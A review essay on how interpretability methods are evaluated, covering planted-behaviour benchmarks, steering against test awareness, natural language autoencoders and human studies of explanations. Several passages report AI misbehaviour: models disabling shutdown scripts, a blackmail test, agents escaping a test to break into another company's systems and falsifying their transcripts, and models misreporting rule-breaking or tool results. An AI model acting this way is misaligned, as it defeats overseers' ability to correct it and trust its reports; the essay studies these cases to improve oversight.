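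Zhou, Huang and Li propose treating validation more like a clinical trial, where researchers plan carefully and report harms as well as benefits. At a minimum, they want researchers to use three different methods in every paper, compare them with random scores, choose measures before looking at the explanations, and report results for the whole test set. With more effort, researchers would also mask the important positions and compare the effect with random masking. Researchers who also run laboratory experiments would register their targets in advance and sample them from across the range of scores, rather than testing only the most promising.

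Reporting every case would make it much harder to present a lucky example as typical. The proposal's rule that researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree is less convincing, since one of the methods may be suited to the right question. A trial also needs an agreed outcome, which here could be finding the binding site or describing the network. The same explanation can succeed at one and fail at the other.

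### Whether planted mechanisms are realistic

In all the tests with planted behaviours, the planted mechanism may be easier to find, or stranger, than one that arises in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their trojans may be easier to find than real bugs, because planting creates an unusually strong link between trigger and output. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow topic leaves a trace in its activations even on unrelated text. Subtracting the original model's activations and amplifying the difference was often enough to reveal the topic, but auditors of a real model often have no suitable original for this comparison.

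The most direct evidence comes from Szablewski and colleagues, who built 61 small models, using seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although they checked this only for the cake quirk.

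One of their methods, meant to be more realistic, mixed the quirk into the data for one of the developer's own training stages instead of adding it to a finished model. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk in them 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. Models that had learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers were also hard, at 16.3% on average. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied by quirk and base model, so adjusting benchmark scores by a fixed amount would not correct them.

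That supports the view that standard planted models are too easy, but damage from training can also make them too hard. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured what else changes when researchers plant a behaviour. The released Pando models in their sample, which had learned to answer with a bare "yes" or "no", kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with the same rules but a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most.

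In a new set of models with planted biases in medical advice, the relationship between a model's quality and how much a tool revealed depended on the bias. Among models biased by race, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models biased by gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality. These are correlations, and Wang, Bau and Wallace don't claim that the damage to the models changed the tools' results.

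Zhong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both defend such benchmarks by arguing that a method which fails on a simple planted model is unlikely to work on a real one, but this follows only if the planted model is easier in every way that matters to the method. Planted models may not always meet this condition. The logit lens may have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged, and a gradient method may have done poorly in InterpBench because the gradients were unusually small.

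A failure is stronger evidence when it recurs in models that different teams built in different ways. SAEs gave no reliable benefit in Pando and little in AuditBench, and Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because they gave so little signal. The three studies used different base models and planted different behaviours, so together they are fair evidence that SAEs, as automated investigators now use them, rarely add much to a search for a planted behaviour. They don't rule out that skilled people can succeed with SAEs, as happened in the auditing game.

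Comparisons with naturally trained networks are rarer. InterpBench includes one for 11 of its tasks. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, semi-synthetic and ordinarily trained transformers, ablated everything ACDC had rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. On this measure, the semi-synthetic models resembled the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled models did. But all the networks were tiny and each performed a single task, so the result provides little evidence about hidden behaviour in a large language model.

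## Practical tasks and investigations of deployed models

Developers need help with the models they release, and benchmarks with planted behaviours test this only indirectly. Two other kinds of evidence are controlled comparisons, which measure whether an interpretability method or a simpler method does better on the same task, and case reports, in which investigators describe how a method helped them explain something a real model did. Interpretability methods have mostly done badly in the comparisons, while the case reports are often impressive. This is partly because comparisons count failures as well as successes, whereas people seldom write a case report about a tool that found nothing.

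### Comparisons with simpler methods

Someone who wants a chatbot to behave differently can usually just tell it to, so a steering method is worth using only if it works better than a written instruction. Researchers have often skipped this comparison and measured interpretability methods only against each other. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls this "grading on a curve" and credits AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others, with showing that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

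AxBench's steering test measures control. A direction could correspond exactly to one of the model's concepts and still change behaviour less effectively than a prompt written in English. The result weakens the claim that finding such directions already gives developers their best way to control a model.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes limited to a few SAE entries largely failed to hold up better on unfamiliar data than probes trained on raw activations. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had predicted that they would, because a probe trained on raw activations can pick up anything that happens to predict the label in its training examples, such as the length of the text, and a probe limited to a few SAE entries has fewer ways to do this. SAEs did similarly badly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge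 from a model. In one result, SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, but the SAE did worse when all the text was in English.

Results like these are easy to misread, because "holds up better" could mean two things. Suppose an ordinary probe falls from 95% accuracy on familiar data to 85% on new data, and an SAE probe falls from 88% to 82%. The SAE probe has lost fewer points, but anyone who has to choose one for the new data should still choose the ordinary probe. (These numbers are invented.)

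The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. They hoped to turn any activation into something readable, and they measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active entries. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but when they improved accuracy, they couldn't tell what the somewhat smaller error allowed an SAE to do. They write that they learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks, and that without those tasks they would have struggled to decide confidently whether to continue.

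The team decided to give SAEs lower priority. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or its internal record of which people and places it knows facts about. When researchers already know what they are looking for, though, the team thinks they do better to build a dataset of examples and study that. The decision shows that SAEs had not been useful enough to justify the time the team was spending on them, but it doesn't settle whether SAE features are real.

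Shone and Dunlap (2026) report more encouraging results for single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons in openly available models by what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, without training anything or labelling examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods. Classifiers are a demanding comparison because they need labelled examples of the harm, which a safety team may not have when it faces a new kind of harm.

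Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the network. This should change a developer's decision about whether a model is safe to publish, but she would not learn it from a low test score alone.

### Choosing tasks that stand in for the goal

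Drawing on their experience with SAEs, Nanda and colleagues recommend that a team first name the goal it cares about, such as detecting a model that is secretly pursuing its own aims. Nobody can measure progress on that goal directly, partly because the most worrying models don't exist yet. The team therefore picks a proxy task, which it can measure on today's models, and asks whether success on it would make the team believe it had come closer to the goal, a test that better SAE reconstruction fails.

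A proxy task can be a prediction that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, which is close to what Morcos and Leavitt asked for in 2020. It doesn't have to be a product feature. The DeepMind team also allows research driven by curiosity, provided researchers limit their exploration time (the team aims for about two weeks) and then try to show that their findings help with something.

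They also recommend trying the easiest method first, and one of their own investigations shows why. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a simulated computer terminal. After learning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, although its behaviour looked like self-protection. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

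No one needed to look inside the network. The explanation came with a prediction that could have failed, which is an advantage over many explanations built from activations. But it may not extend to other models. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The obvious danger with proxies is over-optimisation. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that detects a lie only when the model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. They advise researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal and to replace it when it does. This advice is sensible, but the most important differences between today's models and future ones are unknown, so a team can't test its proxy against them.

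A second objection is that important discoveries don't come from planning backwards from a goal. One commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only ideas that would bring benefits within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs and says its members disagree about how much of it to fund. But the team claims that interpretability already attracts more undirected science than it should because researchers enjoy doing it.

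Past discoveries give defenders of basic science some support. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several that later improved AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method and used it to find what was then a state-of-the-art image classifier. Researchers later discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. These examples show that basic research can improve AI systems, but not how often it does, because a list of successes leaves out the discoveries that led nowhere.

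### Judging research by the actions it enables

Orgad and colleagues want the whole field to adopt a practical standard. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability, and they count only actions that people would not otherwise have taken. Work is more actionable if it specifies an exact action instead of a vague one ("could inform safety research"), and if it shows that the action helps instead of leaving it untested.

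One of their examples of an exact and tested action comes from robotics. Researchers used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected a model, to find demonstrations that were making a robot worse at its task. The researchers got state-of-the-art results using 33% of the original training data.

They think such examples are too rare. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. They also point to a study which found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas, not for changing how they train, design or evaluate models. They argue that journals and conferences accept a paper for a new method whether or not anyone can use it, and may dismiss a working application as "merely engineering".

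Their remedy is to compare interpretability methods with standard ones, including prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that an intervention leaves other abilities intact and still works in new settings. They also keep faithfulness as a criterion. They don't ask every paper to meet the standard at once, and they accept much of David Bau's case for curiosity-driven work. Bau, a researcher at Northeastern University, defends such work on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

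The weaker part of their argument is the claim that a successful application is evidence that an insight is true. One of their examples is model editing, in which a developer changes a few weights to make a model state a new fact. The methods grew out of the idea that MLP layers store facts like a lookup table. But Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The edit is useful either way, so a researcher can't infer from its success whether the lookup-table account is right about that layer.

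*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects from the opposite direction. It argues that interpretability has overhead that simpler methods avoid, so once everyone judges it by the same scores, the work that survives will be "whatever cleared that bar", whether or not it produced understanding. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding networks or to improving scores. The risk of selecting work that produces no understanding is real, as model editing shows. But researchers don't have to choose between the two goals, because they can pick tasks on which a wrong account of the model would fail. One such task is predicting what a model will do after an intervention nobody has tried, where a steering direction that works by luck would not help.

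### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's favourite example of practical interpretability is a case report from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on the model and found that the rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and when it did, it took the most ethical action available.

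Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. Sonnet 4.5 now misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic later built such directions for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers give the model a prompt stating that it is undergoing testing and a matching prompt that doesn't, and take the difference between the activations at each layer $\ell$:

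$$v_\ell = h_\ell(\text{test prompt}) - h_\ell(\text{matched prompt}).$$

Steering against awareness then replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell - \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Simpler methods would have struggled here. For example, telling a model that it is not in a test might well make it suspicious. Nanda and colleagues say they couldn't think of any method they would expect to work better than steering. Steering directions from SAEs did not work better than the plain one, though they would have expected SAEs to give a cleaner direction.

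The interpretation of the 8% depends on what the direction represents. Sonnet 4.5 may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, in which case removing the suspicion revealed how it would otherwise act. But the direction might also include concepts such as rules, caution and being judged, because a prompt about testing could evoke those too. Subtracting them could make a model behave worse even if its suspicion had made no difference. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is not what happened. They also wonder whether the direction tracks a sense that the scenario is fictional, which is not quite the same as a sense of being tested.

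Subtracting the direction on ordinary requests that don't look like tests would help distinguish these accounts. The model's behaviour should change little if the direction carries only awareness of tests, but should get worse if it also carries caution. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show how much misbehaviour comes simply from disturbing the network.

Even on the favourable reading, the 8% was measured on artificial tests at one steering strength, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave with real users. It did give Anthropic a good reason not to take the 0% at face value, even without knowing exactly what the direction meant. Anthropic would need to know that to claim that the model's good behaviour depended on being watched.

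### Putting activations into words

Anthropic has since turned to activation verbalizers to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their version a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and they used it in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6.

1. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, the reconstructor without its later layers.
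2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to go from the list to the activation. The pair now recovers about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variation in the activations.
3. The main training drops the lists. The verbalizer describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$, from which the reconstructor produces a guess, $R(z)$.
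4. The verbalizer gets a reward that depends on how close the guess is, in its basic form

$$r = -\|h - R(z)\|_2^2,$$

and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the same error.

The reward doesn't check whether the description is true, so it doesn't penalize the verbalizer for a false sentence that leads to an accurate reconstruction. For instance, naming a king when the passage mentioned only his dynasty still indicates the right country and period. The second step is another source of error because it teaches the verbalizer to imitate another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they haven't measured.

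The two networks might also have developed a private code, so that the reconstructor decodes the English differently from how a person would read it. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must be relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, though the descriptions can still be false.

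A language model extracted checkable claims from the descriptions and compared them with the original passages. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved, as one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on truth. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more often true when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

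All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can verify by reading it. An auditor mainly wants to know about statements such as "the model suspects a test", which cannot be looked up anywhere. Trusting themes over details seems reasonable for claims about what a model is thinking too, but nobody has measured how well it works for them.

### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

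Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked such claims indirectly, by changing how likely the model should be to suspect a test and observing whether the descriptions changed too. For each of Opus 4.6's responses, they generated a description for each of 50 random words and counted the model as suspecting a test if any description referred to one. Another model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

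The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. On all six evaluations where steering was tried, steering towards awareness of testing raised the measure and steering against it lowered the measure. Rewriting test questions to resemble real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

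This is good evidence that the measure goes up and down with the model's suspicion. It is poor evidence about absolute rates, as the researchers themselves say. The baseline of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which makes 5% a generous threshold. The rule about 50 words matters even more. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, then

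$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049,$$

so the method would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. With a 1% chance, it would flag about 39%.

The rule can also miss a model's awareness of being tested. Suppose a model considers whether it is in a test during only 10 words of a 3,000-word response. A sample of fifty random words would include at least one of those ten only about 15% of the time. Something similar happened in a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model wrote down its suspicions in some responses, but the verbalizer detected awareness less often than a reader of the text would have. Sampling explains only part of this, because even the descriptions of words right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

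Their most controlled experiment reused the model from the hidden-objective auditing game. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data, and NLAs also helped when agents could search all of that data. SAEs trained on the same general text as the NLAs didn't reliably help in either case. The pretraining data contained the false research paper that had taught the model about the flaws. When agents could search only that data, search alone worked so well that the NLA added nothing.

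NLAs beat SAEs at this task, but it's less clear that they did so by reading activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had learned about the flaws, so its own weights contained the same knowledge. It mentioned the flaws even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?", and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out the model's knowledge. An auditor can use that information whichever network it comes from, but a description that mentions reward models at a particular word doesn't show that the model's activations represented them there. One way to check would be to feed the verbalizer activations from a version of the model without the special training, and count how often it still mentions reward models.

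*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a blunter version of this complaint. It argues that NLAs fail as a way to understand models because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and fail as a way to monitor them because the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both facts. They recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then testing them in other ways.

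### From a hypothesis to a cause

Their best example of this involves a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned others.

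The researchers guessed that the training data contained conversations in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such conversations. This is strong support, because the guess was specific and the search could have found none. To show that these examples caused the behaviour, developers would have to train a version of the model without them.

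In a second case, Opus 4.6 had to compute a sum whose answer was 491, using a calculator rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how a model's internal features affect its output, also showed that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception too, but only at the word where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers took this as a sign that the model noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs support the account of the arithmetic but don't show whether "deception" is the right word.

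Training records show that a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke a rule against using macros and then set a variable in its script stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. The researchers tried to study the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 by asking it for an odd number and including a line in the prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description produced a steering direction that made odd answers more common. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

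### Investigations of the 2026 incidents

As far as outsiders can tell, investigators of the best-known incident of 2026 used none of these tools. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. METR could not query the main model involved. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the two published reports, 142 pages in all, and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

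The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry argues that this is a reason to read what a model computes as well as what it writes, and that the incident can't count as a failure of methods nobody tried. But it also isn't evidence that those methods would have worked. As Henry acknowledges, the DeepMind team had warned seven months earlier that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods, a description that fits these agents.

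Two reports listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page concern misbehaviour by its own models. One assesses recent cybersecurity incidents, and the other, from October 2026, describes unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team has invested significantly in such investigations, which often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its situation drove its decisions. An answer to either question is a claim about why a particular run went wrong. An investigator could test it by repeating the run without the suspected cause and seeing whether the misbehaviour stops.

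Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these investigations are one reason his team has changed direction. The team had long aimed to explain fully how networks work, starting from their components and how those interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continued to do some basic science.

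Another reason he gives is a concern that written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make reading a model's written reasoning, the strongest alternative to interpretability methods, less reliable. That increases the need for methods that work on activations, but it isn't evidence that the current ones are accurate.

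Two major teams have now made roughly the same change. Their agreement is some evidence that the change is right, since both had spent years on the earlier approach. But they based their decisions on their own successes and frustrations, and the successes are mainly case reports.

### What case reports leave out

An investigation that succeeds with an interpretability tool doesn't reveal how often the tool fails. The miss rate is the share of real problems that a tool doesn't find, and it matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 20% of models have a certain hidden flaw, and that a tool wrongly reports the flaw in 5% of sound models. If its miss rate is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to

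$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%.$$

If its miss rate is 80%, the chance is still about 17%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the audit. Both tools could produce the same few striking successes. The blackmail test is a rare case in which misses on a real model could be seen, and only because the model had written its suspicions down. The reason to use a verbalizer is to find suspicions the model does not write down, but no one has a list of those to count misses against.

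Case reports also lack a comparison group. By Orgad and colleagues' definition, the language bug is a success for interpretability only if the developers wouldn't have found the faulty data anyway. They might have, since a model that answers English questions in Russian gives developers a reason to look for Russian answers in its training data. Careful reading alone explained Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown. The fairest test would give the same transcripts to a second team without the NLA and record how long each team took and every wrong lead it followed. A company that audits each new model could do this routinely. If it also logged the investigations in which its tools contributed nothing, it could begin to estimate a miss rate.

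## Studies of people who use explanations

Unlike case reports, experiments with people compare how they perform with and without an explanation. Researchers either give the explanation to only some participants or test the same participants before and after they see it. Most of these experiments measure how well people predict a model's output, how often they notice its mistakes, or how good their own decisions are when the model advises them. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who has learned a model's rule may predict its errors without recognising them as errors, and someone who copies an accurate model may make good decisions without understanding it. Many studies also ask people how helpful they found the explanation, which is much easier to measure.

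### Predicting the model

A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs. In a forward simulation test, a participant studies examples with explanations and then predicts the model's output on new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output on an edited version of that input.

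These tests are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who can see the explanation while predicting that output can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, participants can also do well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided the first problem by never explaining the test inputs, and the second by choosing inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

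The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the models' outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. LIME raised their average accuracy on the income model by 11.3 percentage points, from 70.7% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). Explanations that cited a similar known case, called a prototype, raised accuracy on counterfactual predictions, which concern how a model would respond to a changed input, by 9.5 points from 63.1% (interval about 1 to 18 points).

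No other improvement was statistically significant. The paper reports 20 such comparisons on overlapping data, and at the 5% level about one would look significant by chance, so even the two significant results need to be replicated. The intervals are also wide enough that the other methods could still have useful benefits.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of heat maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the responses of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied 15 images with the model's outputs, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the outputs for seven new images, with no maps visible. One group trained with maps unrelated to the model, in case any highlighting made people look more carefully.

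Each of three models had a different task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

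| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradients | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| GradCAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

GradCAM helped most with the huskies, improving predictions by about 21 points, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. Highlighted snow is enough to reveal the husky model's rule, but a fox's highlighted ear could matter for its shape, size or colour. As evidence, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. But most of that pattern comes from comparing three tasks that also differ in many other ways.

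They also found that maps with better deletion scores, a common measure of faithfulness, were not more useful and were, if anything, slightly less useful. Picard and colleagues found that deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, so this result is weak evidence about faithfulness itself. It is still good evidence that developers shouldn't use deletion scores to choose which maps to show people.

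Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Do *all* birds fly?", and asked them to predict its answer to a variant, such as "Do *some* birds fly?" People predicted better when they also saw GPT-4's written explanation of its answer. The explanations also helped other language models make these predictions, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one that already predicted well without them.

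Justifications that a model wrote after answering helped the judges at least as much as reasoning it wrote before answering. A justification can help people predict a model's other answers without being faithful, probably because it reveals what the model will assert. If a model writes that penguins can't fly, a reader can guess its answers to several other questions about birds, no matter how it reached its original answer. The benefit also varies with the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions.

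### Noticing mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, multiplying each feature by a fixed amount and adding up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's prediction. The versions gave the same predictions on almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

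In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its output. Judging from the test statistics, their advantage was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the advice.

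The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a repeat of the experiment with 750 people and lower prices, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations.

An unfaithful explanation can't have caused this, because the amounts shown were the model's entire calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In a later experiment people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It also disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both results are consistent with distraction, and the message is an easy remedy wherever software can detect unusual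 cases.

### Deciding with a model's advice

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people judge when to accept a model's advice, and early experiments seemed to confirm this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

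Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews, or answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation that highlighted words. Across the three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence.

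Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of cases, a person's overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are her accuracy on the cases the AI gets right and wrong. Suppose $p = 0.84$ and an explanation raises $a_{\text{right}}$ from 95% to 97% but lowers $a_{\text{wrong}}$ from 60% to 50%. (The last four figures are invented.) Her overall accuracy stays at about 89%, yet she now misses half of the AI's errors instead of 40%. If the reason for keeping a person involved is to catch those errors, the explanation has made her worse at the job.

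One of the researchers, not the AI, wrote the explanations for the law questions, condensing them from an exam preparation book and writing arguments for the wrong options in the same style. These explanations could match the AI's reasoning only by accident, yet people still did worse on the AI's wrong answers after reading an argument for them. This is a real example of what Jacovi and Goldberg showed with an invented highlighter, that an unfaithful explanation could win people's trust.

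In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people's incomes were above a threshold. The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (less than 1% of the variation), but it did significantly affect how often people followed the prediction (about 3% of the variation). Explanations led people to follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy but didn't detect this, though exploratory analyses suggested that persuasive text made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A newer model might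 both predict and argue better than GPT-4o.

The experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did not find the same pattern. Participants answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and participants may have been reluctant to change their first answers.

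*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results differ so much between tasks. An explanation can improve a decision only if it adds relevant information that the person wasn't already using. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text, where most people don't know what to look for. They added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, presumably because people already notice words like "terrible". The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that provide it.

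### What ratings leave out

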